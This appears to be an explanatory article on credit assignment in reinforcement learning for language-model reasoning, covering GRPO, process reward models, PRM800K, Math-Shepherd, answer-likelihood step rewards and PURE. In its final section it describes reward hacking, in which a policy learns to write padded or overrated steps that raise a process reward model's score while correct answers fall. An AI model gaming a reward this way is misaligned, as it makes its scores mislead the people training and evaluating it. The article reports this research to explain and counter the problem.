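# Rewarding reasoning steps by the likelihood of a known answer

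## Three ways to reward a chain of reasoning

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a math question, current models usually write out a reasoning chain before the final answer. Developers improve these chains with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions, a rule scores each attempt, and training makes text that scored well more likely. The model is called the policy, because it acts as a rule for choosing the next token, and the score is called the reward.

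Developers can reward a chain of reasoning in three ways. An outcome reward gives the whole chain one number based on its final answer, usually 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A process reward gives each step its own number, which normally comes from a process reward model (PRM), a separate model trained to score reasoning steps. After each step, the third method measures the probability that the policy assigns to the correct answer and rewards the step for any increase. It does not need a second model or anyone's judgment of the steps.

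Take the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. The reference answer, the known correct answer stored with the question, is 47. Suppose the policy writes four steps. In step 1 it counts 33 multiples of 3. In step 2 it counts 20 multiples of 5 and adds the two counts to get 53. In step 3 it finds that the 6 multiples of 15 were counted twice, and in step 4 it subtracts 6 from 53 to get 47.

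### From a reward to a change in the model

Training aims to maximise the average reward over all the chains the policy might write. That average is a sum over every possible chain of its probability times its reward, and nobody can enumerate the chains. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard way round this. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the average reward is itself an average:

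gradient of average reward = average over chains of (reward × gradient of the chain's log-probability)

Sampling can estimate an average, so the trainer samples some chains from the policy and computes, for each one, the small change to the model's parameters that would make that chain more probable. It multiplies each change by the chain's reward and applies the combined result. This is a policy gradient method, and the simplest version is called REINFORCE. A chain's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the reward multiplies a separate term for each token.

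With rewards of 0 and 1, the rule as it stands makes successes more probable, while failures have no effect. Trainers usually subtract a comparison value, or baseline, from the reward, and the difference is called the advantage. Text with a positive advantage becomes more probable and text with a negative one less so. Subtracting the baseline does not bias the gradient, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the baseline's contribution averages to zero (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026, *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*). A good baseline also reduces the noise in the gradient.

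Where should the baseline come from? The older algorithm PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict it at each token, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several chains for the same question and the chains serve as each other's baseline. The advantage of chain i is

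Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the policy writes eight chains for the counting question, and two end at 47 and six at 53. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct chain gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. In general, as *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out, a correct chain's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong chains to correct ones. If only one of the eight were correct, it would get +2.65, whether the policy reached the answer by reasoning or by guessing. The full algorithm limits how far a single update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, but neither changes how credit is distributed within a chain.

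### One number for every token

In a successful chain, every token gets an advantage of +1.73, whether it belongs to the insight about multiples of 15, the subtraction or any filler in between. In a failed chain, every token gets −0.58, even though the first two steps are correct and may match the opening of a successful chain word for word. Mishra and colleagues prove in general that under an outcome reward, GRPO's advantage does not depend on a token's position in the chain. Working out which steps caused a success or a failure is called credit assignment, and an outcome reward leaves it to averaging over many chains.

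The averaging partly works. If all eight chains open with the same two steps, those steps receive two pushes of +1.73 and six of −0.58, which cancel (leaving aside an adjustment that GRPO makes for chain length). Step 3 occurs only in the successful chains, so its total is positive. Uniform credit is therefore noisy rather than systematically wrong, but real chains seldom overlap so neatly, and they can be very long. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, puts a typical chain at about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and about 23,000 for the model DeepSeek-R1 on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Zhang judges that uniform credit works reasonably well for single chains of reasoning but breaks down for agents that act over many turns.

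A failed chain can contain many sound steps. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, find the first mistake in each of a set of incorrect chains. More than 60% of those mistakes came after the fiftieth step. An outcome reward penalises all the correct steps before the mistake as much as the mistake itself.

The problem is worse when every chain in the group fails. If all eight chains stop at 53, every reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are also 0. The formula then divides zero by zero, and implementations set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. The policy therefore learns nothing from the question. The same happens when every chain succeeds, though that loss matters less.

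Adjusting the formula does not help when all the rewards in a group are equal. *Selective Rollout* (2026) examines several GRPO variants and observes that any baseline computed from such a group gives zero advantage. DAPO drops these groups and samples new questions to replace them, which keeps the batch full but does not recover the computation already used on the discarded groups.

Groups in which every attempt fails are common on hard tasks. On a curated set of Olympiad-level problems, Yang and colleagues found no correct chain in more than 80% of groups at the start of training. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, trained a small model to act in two simulated environments. In the first round, all attempts failed in 9 of 16 groups for household tasks and in 14 of 16 for online shopping. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports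 a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems where every attempt fails and relative model performance across training checkpoints. This correlation may not show that such groups cause harm, since a weaker model will fail more often whatever the cause of its weakness.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner demonstration in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They trained models to produce one film quotation, rewarding them only when the exact words appeared. Qwen2-7B produced the quotation 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and reached only 10%. The larger Qwen3-8B never produced it before or after training. This kind of reward cannot reinforce a behaviour that the policy never samples.

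### Scoring the steps

Process rewards address both problems by giving feedback more often. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) describes the difference between process and outcome rewards as one of temporal resolution, because process rewards are revealed at each step, while outcome rewards reveal only the total for the chain. A process reward model (PRM) takes a prefix, meaning the question plus the steps written so far, and scores the latest step. For the counting problem, it would return four scores, one for each step, and it would also score the steps of a failed chain.

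*DeepSeekMath* shows one way to use such scores in GRPO. The trainer normalises the scores of all steps in all chains of the group by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Each token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. In a four-step chain, the advantage of a token in step 3 therefore includes the scores of steps 3 and 4 but not those of steps 1 and 2, which the token could not have influenced.

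Clay and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem that it solved in about 4% of attempts. An outcome reward raised that to 10%. A process reward for reaching any of five known milestones in the solution raised it to 92%. This is close to a best case, because the researchers built the reward around one problem and a judge model only had to look for the milestones. When the researchers trained the model to suppress the correct solution before applying the rewards, neither reward restored it, although the process reward led the model to recover some of the milestones.

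*VeriGate* (2026) argues that an outcome reward with a trustworthy checker is hard to cheat, whereas a PRM is a learned model whose scores can be biased or badly calibrated, and the policy can learn to exploit its errors. Training a PRM also requires many labelled steps, which take a lot of human work or repeated sampling to produce. Fan and colleagues avoided the labels by asking a general-purpose model to judge, yes or no, whether each step made progress. Success on household tasks in familiar rooms rose from 66.3% with plain GRPO to 90.0% with their method. However, the scorer's input included whether the episode had succeeded, so its scores partly distributed a known outcome across the steps.

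### Measuring the answer's probability

Answer likelihood is the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer if made to answer right after a given prefix of the reasoning. It uses the reference answer at every step, whereas an outcome reward uses it only once, at the end. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this probability.

In *PACR*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) cut the finished chain into steps at each line break and at each full stop followed by a space, and merge any fragment shorter than five tokens into the step before it. To score a prefix, they append a short phrase such as "So the final answer is" and the opening of an answer box, then feed in the tokens of the reference answer. The policy assigns each of those tokens a probability, given everything before it. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the log of the answer likelihood.

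For the counting problem, suppose the policy's vocabulary splits 47 into the tokens "4" and "7". After step 3, the policy gives "4" a probability of 0.5, and gives "7" a probability of 0.8 if "4" comes first. The answer likelihood is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and its logarithm is −0.693 − 0.223 ≈ −0.92.

Scoring a known answer doesn't require generating one. A model writes an answer one token at a time, but it can evaluate all the tokens of an existing answer together. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about whole chains, which need only one pass over the reference answer and no sampled answer. Scoring every step takes one such evaluation per prefix, or five for a four-step chain, counting the empty prefix.

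The step gain is the change in this logarithm that one step brings about:

step gain of step k = ln p(answer after step k) − ln p(answer after step k − 1)

As an invented example, suppose the answer's probability is 0.02 before any reasoning and 0.05, 0.04, 0.40 and 0.90 after steps one through four. The last column gives the advantage under an outcome reward, again assuming two of eight chains are correct.

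| Prefix ends after | Answer likelihood | Logarithm | Change in probability | Step gain | GRPO advantage, outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.02 | −3.91 | | | |
| Step 1: 33 multiples of 3 | 0.05 | −3.00 | +0.03 | +0.92 | +1.73 |
| Step 2: 20 multiples of 5, total 53 | 0.04 | −3.22 | −0.01 | −0.22 | +1.73 |
| Step 3: 6 numbers counted twice | 0.40 | −0.92 | +0.36 | +2.30 | +1.73 |
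| Step 4: 53 − 6 = 47 | 0.90 | −0.11 | +0.50 | +0.81 | +1.73 |

The gains add up to 3.81, which is ln(0.90/0.02), because each intermediate logarithm is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the first and last. The sum measures how much the whole chain changed the log-probability of the answer, and each gain is one step's share of that change. A chain that starts at 0.02 can gain at most 3.91 in total, because no probability exceeds 1. If a trainer rewards only some of the gains, or weights them unevenly, the rewards no longer add up to the total change, and the policy learns to pursue a different goal.

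The logarithm measures ratios. Rises from 0.001 to 0.01 and from 0.1 to 1 both multiply the probability by ten, so both produce a gain of ln 10, or 2.30. On the plain probability scale, the first rise would be worth 0.009 and the second 0.9. The choice of scale can therefore change which step scores highest. In the table, the final subtraction has the largest plain change in probability, but step 3, where the policy identifies the double counting, has the largest step gain. Logarithms also preserve a useful signal on questions the policy can barely answer, where every probability is tiny, but they give full weight to changes between probabilities that are all negligible in practice.

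Step 2 has a negative gain although nothing in it is false. It leaves the number 53 in the prefix, and a policy that had to answer at that point would tend to answer 53. The gain measures how well the prefix supports an immediate answer. The chance that the policy would get the question right if it kept reasoning from the same prefix is a different quantity, and it might well be higher after step 2 than before it. Estimating that chance requires sampling many continuations. Zhang warns more generally against merging predictive value, information gain and causal contribution into a single notion of credit.

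Because the score depends on the policy's own likelihoods, the score of a fixed chain changes as training changes the policy. A correct step also gets no reward if the policy is too weak to use it.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) splits the chain into blocks of roughly equal token count, ending each at a line break. It also averages the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens instead of summing them. With a two-token answer, averaging halves every gain in the table. For a single question, this only rescales the gains, but across a dataset it stops long answers from producing larger rewards than short ones.

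### Two meanings of "dense"

Papers on these methods often describe their rewards as "dense" rather than "sparse", but "dense" can mean two things. It can mean that a chain receives a fractional score where an outcome reward would give 0 or 1, or that each step receives a score.

*GeneralThinker* (2026) uses "dense" in the graded sense. It replaces the policy's own answer at the end of the chain with the reference answer, takes the log-likelihood as the reward, and calls the result a dense signal "at the response level". The four-step chain above would receive one number, −0.11. Kwiatkowski and colleagues likewise describe likelihood rewards as potentially denser while giving one per chain. Yoon and colleagues use "dense" to describe how often rewards are given. They apply "sparse" even to a graded score, the share of a chain's steps with a positive gain, which would be 0.75 for the example.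 Clay and colleagues apply "dense" both to a score for how closely a finished response resembles the target text and to their step-by-step milestones.

Graded rewards and frequent rewards fix different problems. If eight chains all end in 53, the model will hardly ever assign the correct answer, 47, exactly the same probability after each one, so a graded reward yields nonzero advantages where an outcome reward yields none. But with grading alone, every token in a chain still gets the same credit. Frequent rewards can give different steps in a chain different credit, even when each step gets only a 0 or 1. Grading also carries a risk in GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies trivial differences between near-identical chains. Fan and colleagues guard against the same effect in their step scores by setting a minimum for the divisor.

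*Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) tested the two properties separately on an agent that handles retail tasks over many turns. A graded reward spread evenly over the turns scored 0.563 on held-out tasks, compared with 0.484 for a binary reward and 0.522 for the untrained model. Cutting the graded reward to three levels kept 96% of the advantage, so fine gradation hardly mattered. Concentrating the reward on particular turns lowered the score to 0.510, about the same as shuffling the per-turn scores (0.513). In this experiment, the benefit came from breaking ties between attempts, and trying to pick out the right turns lowered the score.

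A frequency reward can also use more compute than its gains justify. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) examined a reward that scores each step by sampling continuations from it. These continuations made up 91% of the tokens generated. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the reward beat plain GRPO when compared per training update, but it finished 14.3 percentage points behind when both methods used the same number of tokens, and 7.8 points behind at equal training time. Answer likelihood avoids generating those continuations, although the extra scoring passes still take time.

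## Labelling steps by hand and by repeated completion: PRM800K and Math-Shepherd

A process reward model learns from steps that are labelled, usually as right or wrong. Outcome labels cost almost nothing, because a program can compare a chain's final answer with the reference answer. Steps in the middle of a chain have no reference value, so the first researchers paid people to read and label them.

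### Marking the first mistake

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), an early work from DeepMind, used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Annotators saw a problem, its reference solution and a solution written by a 70-billion-parameter model. They marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before the marked one counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect.

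Candidates for the labelling work had to judge at least three of four trial solutions correctly, and only 21 of 91 were accepted. The researchers later discarded the labels of four of them, who had disagreed too often with others on problems that two people had labelled. This left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. The remaining annotators agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time. Solutions with a correct final answer were harder to judge. Annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether all their reasoning was sound, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was only 0.34.

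The step labels made little difference to how often the system got the right answer. Each reward model helped choose among 96 sampled solutions per problem. The final answer was wrong in 14.8% of cases with a reward model trained on outcomes and in 14.1% with one trained on steps. Among solutions with the right answer, 4.4% contained a faulty step with the outcome-trained model and 3.5% with the step-trained model, a gap much smaller than the disagreement between raters. The difference in faulty reasoning was larger without a reward model. A policy trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone used faulty reasoning in 19.8% of its correct solutions, compared with 11.4% for one trained to imitate written solutions, although their final-answer error rates were similar. One solution reached the right number of face masks through faulty reasoning that included the sentence "Tyrion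 goes out 6 face masks every day".

Outcome labels may have done so well because the reward model trained on them learned to judge steps. It agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer internally, and they warn that this may hold only for simple mathematics.

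### 800,000 labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more labels. It used MATH, a dataset of competition problems, and a model fine-tuned from GPT-4 that wrote one step per line. Human labellers, working with the data company Scale, rated each step positive, neutral or negative. A positive step was correct, reasonable, easy to verify and moved the solution forward. A neutral step met every condition except the last, and any other step was negative. The labellers saw the final answer but no worked solution, because a worked solution might have biased them towards one route.

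In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the data, the labellers rated several candidate next steps at each point and could write their own if every candidate was bad. Many solutions then contained long runs of steps that were reasonable but made no progress. In the second phase, the labellers rated the steps of complete solutions and stopped at the first negative one. If step 7 of a 20-step solution was wrong, they labelled only the first seven steps.

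Stopping at the first mistake meant that labelling steps took about as much work as judging a whole solution without an answer key, which also requires looking for the first mistake. It also made the comparison with outcome labels fairer, because both kinds of label carry the same information about a correct solution, and step labels add only the location of the first mistake in an incorrect one.

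Labellers had to match the researchers' judgments on at least 75% of 30 screening questions, and every round included further hidden checks. They produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Without the quality checks and unfinished work, about 800,000 labels remained, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. OpenAI released the collection as PRM800K.

The researchers used active learning to choose which solutions to label, because obvious mistakes teach a reward model little. In each of ten rounds, they sampled many solutions per problem and kept those with a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. Each of these necessarily contained at least one mistake that the PRM had missed. People labelled these solutions, and the researchers retrained the PRM on the results. Because of this selection, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions end in a correct answer, although 73.1% of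 the labelled steps are correct.

Lightman and colleagues estimate that active learning made each label about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. They based this on a simulation in which their largest PRM, instead of people, supervised smaller models, because repeating the experiment with human labellers would have cost too much. When they also retrained the model that selected solutions between rounds there, as they had in the real project, training became unstable and the results did not improve.

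Neither team published a price per label or a total number of hours. Uesato and colleagues mention only a policy of paying at least the local living wage. The PRM800K files record the time spent on each solution. In one sample record, which may not be typical, a labeller took 278 seconds to rate seven candidate steps for a problem about greatest common factors, or about 40 seconds per step.

### Selection, not reinforcement learning

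To test the PRM, Lightman and colleagues had a fixed model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The PRM estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the product of these estimates was the solution's score. For example, a solution whose four steps scored 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98 would score 0.83. They report that choosing the highest-scoring solution solved 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 69.6% for a majority vote over the final answers. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%.

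The outcome model was trained on about ten times as many solutions as the PRM, and its solutions were drawn at random, while the PRM's were chosen by active learning. A second experiment removed these differences by training small reward models on identical solutions, with the large PRM supplying the labels. The models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every dataset size. This is better evidence that step labels themselves help, though the labels came from a model. The results also suggest that a small number of step labels works about as well as a large number of outcome labels, which may explain the earlier DeepMind result.

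Lightman and colleagues state that they did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions. Their result shows that a PRM can pick a good solution from a large pool. It does not show whether a policy improves when a PRM rewards its steps, because a policy in training can learn to write steps that the PRM overrates. Readers of OpenAI's own summary, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), could easily miss this distinction, because it opens by describing a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning" but then describes an experiment that generates many solutions and picks the highest-ranked one.

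### Letting a model finish the solution

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, dispensed with the human labellers by changing what a label means. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure it, they cut a solution after the step and have a model, the completer, finish it several times. A program then checks how many of the completions reach the reference answer. There are two ways to turn the count into a label:

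soft label = completions that reach the reference answer / all completions

hard label = 1 if at least one completion reaches it, otherwise 0

In the earlier problem of counting the numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5, the prefix after step 2 contains the total 53, which counts some numbers twice. Suppose five of eight completions subtract the duplicates and reach 47, while three stop at 53. The soft label is 0.625 and the hard label is 1. Suppose another chain starts by miscounting the multiples of 3 as 34. If one completion in eight recounts them and reaches 47, the soft label is 0.125, but the hard label is still 1.

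Wang and colleagues applied the method to about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH, with eight completions per step from a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained the PRM on hard labels, which fit easily into ordinary language-model training. To test it, they had LLaMA2-70B generate 256 solutions to each problem. On 500 MATH problems, the solution that the PRM ranked highest was correct 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an outcome-trained reward model and 39.4% for a majority vote. When DeepSeek-67B generated the solutions, the PRM's lead over the outcome-trained model shrank to 1.7 points. The team also used the PRM as a reward in reinforcement learning, as many later projects have.

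The automatic labels also gave better results on MATH than PRM800K's human labels did. This doesn't show that automatic labels are better in general, because PRM800K contains solutions by a GPT-4 model, whereas the test solutions came from LLaMA models, and the automatic dataset was about four times as large.

To check the labels, the researchers judged 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. With four completions per step from a 70-billion-parameter model, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. This figure doesn't apply to the released dataset, for which a much smaller model wrote eight completions per step. Hard-label accuracy fell when the large model wrote more than four completions, because each extra attempt is another chance to reach the right answer despite a bad step. But soft labels moved closer to the human judgments as the number of completions grew.

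### Searching for the error by halves

Completing the solution after every step is unnecessary if only the first error matters. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) use a method called OmegaPRM to look for that error by binary search. They take a chain with a wrong final answer, cut it in the middle and sample eight completions from the cut. If any completion reaches the reference answer, they treat the first half as sound and search the second; otherwise, they search the first. Each round halves the text left to search, so a 16-step chain needs four rounds, or 32 completions, instead of the 128 needed to label every step.

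The method also stores the completions in a tree and starts new searches from those that failed. It gives priority to failures that branch off from a promising prefix, an automatic counterpart to choosing convincing wrong solutions for PRM800K. With the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues obtained 15 million labels by this method and 200,000 by completing every step. They kept 1.5 million of the 15 million for training.

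The paper's main result is that a version of Gemini Pro improved from 51% to 69.4% on 500 MATH problems. Most of that gain came from sampling many solutions, since a plain majority vote among 64 solutions scored 67.2%. Weighting the votes by the PRM's scores added the remaining 2.2 points. In the same test, a PRM trained on PRM800K added 0.4 points, and one trained on the Math-Shepherd data added nothing.

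Binary search depends on each verdict being right. If the steps up to the midpoint are correct but all eight completions fail, the search moves to the wrong half and labels a correct step as an error. Luo and colleagues reduced this risk by removing questions that were very hard or very easy for the model, but they acknowledge that noise remains.

### How often automatic labels are wrong

Completions mislead in two ways. A capable completer may notice a mistake and repair it, so that a bad step looks good. A weak one may go wrong later, so that a good step looks bad. A short calculation shows why hard labels can't tell these cases apart. If the completer reaches the answer from some prefix with probability q, the chance that at least one of k completions succeeds is

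chance of a hard label of 1 = 1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.1 and k = 8, this is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. The completer might have a 10% chance because the step is wrong and it rarely recovers, or because the step is right and the problem is hard. The label is equally likely to be 1 in both cases. Raising k means fewer right steps are labelled 0, but more wrong steps are labelled 1. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that also take images. Steps labelled correct from very few successes behave in training like mislabelled steps, because those successes often come from a later correction.

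Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, measured both errors on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first mistake. Completers placed the mistake too early mainly on questions they could seldom solve. The strong mathematical model Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct tended to place it too late on questions it could usually solve, because it corrected the mistake and carried on. Better completers therefore place fewer mistakes too early but more too late. As a partial remedy, Ding and colleagues divide the completer's success rate after a step by its success rate on the question from scratch, capped at 1. If the completer succeeds 30% of the time after the step and 40% of the time from scratch, the label becomes 0.75. Together with other changes to the labels and the data, this raised the PRM's score for locating mistakes on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1.

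Agreement with human labels was lower on PRM800K than on the 160 steps from GSM8K. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) made hard labels with seven Qwen2.5 models and found that they matched the human labels only 61.0% to 66.5% of the time. Size did not help much. A general model with 32 billion parameters scored 63.1%, slightly below a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics. The researchers then had another model read the successful completions and count a success as a failure if it depended on correcting the step in question. This raised agreement to between 66.7% and 71.0%.

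This problem may grow as models learn to check their own work. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out that chains with a lot of reflection make the noise worse, since a completer that often revisits earlier steps will recover from more of the bad ones.

Whether all of this counts as noise depends on what the label is for. Xie and colleagues hold that a step is correct or incorrect regardless of which model continues from it. Math-Shepherd defines a good step by how likely it is to lead to the correct answer, so a mistake that the completer reliably repairs does little harm. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared PRMs trained on human labels, on a language model's judgments and on completions. Those trained on human labels were best at finding mistakes on ProcessBench, despite having the least data, and those trained on completions were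 worst, despite having the most. The order was reversed for picking the best of eight solutions. A plausible reason is that picking a solution depends on predicting whether its final answer is correct, and completion labels measure the chance of that.

*LeanPRM* (2026) instead takes step labels from Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check each step of a proof, and uses them to train a model that reads proofs in ordinary prose. The paper reports that most step labels still come from human annotators or completions.

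### What the labels cost

*Beyond the First Error* is one of the few papers to report how much computing this labelling takes. Sampling eight completions for each of almost a million steps took about 23,040 processor-hours on Nvidia A100s, or roughly 83 processor-seconds per step and 10 per completion. Wang and colleagues say that completions are still much cheaper than human annotation, but they do not give the cost of either.

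An illustrative example shows how this compares with answer likelihood. Take a chain of 20 steps, with eight completions after each step and an average of 500 tokens per completion:

20 × 8 × 500 = 80,000 generated tokens

Binary search would need up to five rounds of eight completions, or 20,000 tokens, to find the first error in the same chain. Answer likelihood needs no generated tokens, only 20 short scoring passes plus one for the question alone. If the closing phrase and the answer come to 15 tokens, the 20 passes cover 300 tokens in total, provided the trainer keeps its earlier computations for the prefix in memory. Otherwise, each pass has to process the prefix again.

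However, the labels for a PRM only have to be produced once. Once trained, a PRM can score every step of a new chain in a single pass, whereas answer likelihood needs its 20 passes for every chain throughout training. Answer likelihood avoids the labelling and the training of a second model. The 80,000 tokens have to be generated repeatedly only if the trainer samples completions during reinforcement learning. Researchers have also combined the two approaches by using answer likelihood to produce labels for a PRM.

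Sampling is also imprecise. If the true chance of success is 0.5, an estimate from eight completions has a standard error of about 0.18, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.25. A step that raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.7 would therefore often go unnoticed. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.05 would take about 200 completions per prefix. Answer likelihood has no sampling error, because the model computes the probability directly.

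### Succeeding later and answering now

Answer likelihood is cheaper, but it concerns an immediate answer, whereas completions estimate the chance of success if the policy goes on reasoning, at least when the policy itself writes them. A common notation makes the relation clear:

chance of eventual success = average of p(answer given prefix and continuation), over the continuations the policy might write

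answer likelihood = p(answer given prefix)

Answer likelihood is the probability that the model writes the reference answer immediately after a given step, with no further reasoning. At the end of a chain, no reasoning is left, so this equals the probability that a sampled completion reaches the reference answer, as long as that answer can be written in only one way. At earlier steps, the two probabilities can differ widely.

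One problem in PRM800K asks for the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The answer is 14. Suppose a policy calls the numerator x and writes x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, then simplifies this to 5x = 6x − 14, and finally concludes that x = 14. The probabilities below are invented, and both columns of changes use logarithms so that they are comparable.

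| Prefix ends after | Chance of eventual success | Change in its logarithm | Answer likelihood | Step gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.50 | | 0.03 | |
| x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.92 | +0.61 | 0.04 | +0.29 |
| 5x = 6x − 14 | 0.97 | +0.05 | 0.60 | +2.71 |
| x = 14 | 0.99 | +0.02 | 0.98 | +0.49 |

Setting up the equation is the hard part. Once it is written, the policy will almost certainly finish the problem, so the chance of eventual success rises from 0.50 to 0.92. But a policy that had to answer immediately would still need to solve the equation without writing anything down, so the answer likelihood rises only from 0.03 to 0.04. The equation accounts for 89% of the total rise in the logarithm of the chance of success, but only 8% of the rise in the logarithm of the answer likelihood. The routine algebra on the next line gets most of the step gain, even though the policy would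 nearly always have got it right.

A trainer can soften this effect by crediting each token with the gains of its own step and all later ones, as *DeepSeekMath* does with PRM scores. The equation would then also get credit for the 2.71 gain that follows it. An idle remark placed before the algebra would get this credit too, unless the comparison with other chains cancels it. If each step receives only its own gain, the reward favours steps that immediately make the answer likely over steps that make it possible to reach later.

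## Reinforcement learning with process reward models: PURE and PRIME

Training a policy against a PRM can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to write the kinds of steps that the PRM overrates. The PRM's score then keeps rising while the share of correct answers falls.

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model lists PRMs among the company's unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. It also found it hard to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, because automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labelling did not scale. It held that a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining the PRM takes extra computing and complicates the pipeline. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) describes similar obstacles and adds that a wrong step sometimes helps by ruling out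 an approach.

*Rewarding Progress* (2024) had earlier reported more encouraging results from combining outcome rewards with a PRM that predicts how much each step changes a second model's chance of success. The resulting policies did over 6% better than policies trained on outcome rewards alone, and training was five to six times as sample-efficient.

### Why adding up step scores fails

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame much of the hacking on the way trainers combine step scores. The usual rule credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. When a PRM ranks solutions, however, researchers often take the lowest step score as the score of the whole solution, because one bad step can spoil it. Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, uses the minimum in training too:

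credit of step t = the lowest score from step t to the end, if the chain's worst step is still to come or is step t itself; otherwise 0

Suppose the policy writes a failed reasoning chain when counting the multiples of 3 or 5 up to 100, and a PRM gives its steps the scores below, which are made up for this example.

| Step | PRM score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
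| Restates the question | 0.9 | 2.6 | −0.7 |
| Counts 33 multiples of 3 | 0.9 | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| Counts 20 multiples of 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Concludes that the answer is 53 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Remarks that 53 is about half of 100 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Under the sum, restating the question earns the most credit, and the harmless remark after the mistake offsets nearly all of the mistake's penalty. A second restatement would raise the chain's total by another 0.9. Under the minimum, extra steps with good scores add no credit, and the credit stays within the range of the PRM's scores however long the chain is.

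PURE needs only a small change to the training code. It multiplies each score by a weight that grows steeply as the score falls, then adds up the results as before:

weight of step i = exp(−scoreᵢ/T) / sum of exp(−scoreⱼ/T) over all steps j

With T = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, each step scored 0.9 in the table gets about one ten-millionth as much weight as the mistake.

Cheng and colleagues show the difference on a real chain with three steps of thinking about the problem and six steps of an attempted solution that contains errors. With the sum, the thinking steps had advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 and all six solution steps had negative advantages, so the policy would learn to think about problems without solving them. With the minimum, all nine steps had negative advantages, and the first incorrect step had the largest penalty.

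The table also shows a drawback of using the minimum. The two correct counts get the same blame as the mistake that follows them, much as they would under an outcome reward. The minimum therefore loses some of the detail that a PRM provides, which must be recovered by comparing the chain with others.

Rewarding each step by how much it raises the likelihood of the known answer is less vulnerable to this kind of padding, because a restatement that leaves the likelihood unchanged adds nothing to the total reward. A PRM scores each step separately, so every acceptable step can add to the total.

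### Results with and without reference answers

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K, and it scored 57.5 for locating mistakes on ProcessBench, above the previous best of 56.5. They then used it to train three models on about 8,000 problems from MATH. With summed rewards, training on the Qwen2.5-Math models collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the average benchmark score was about 30, below the 39.5 the 7-billion-parameter model scored before training.

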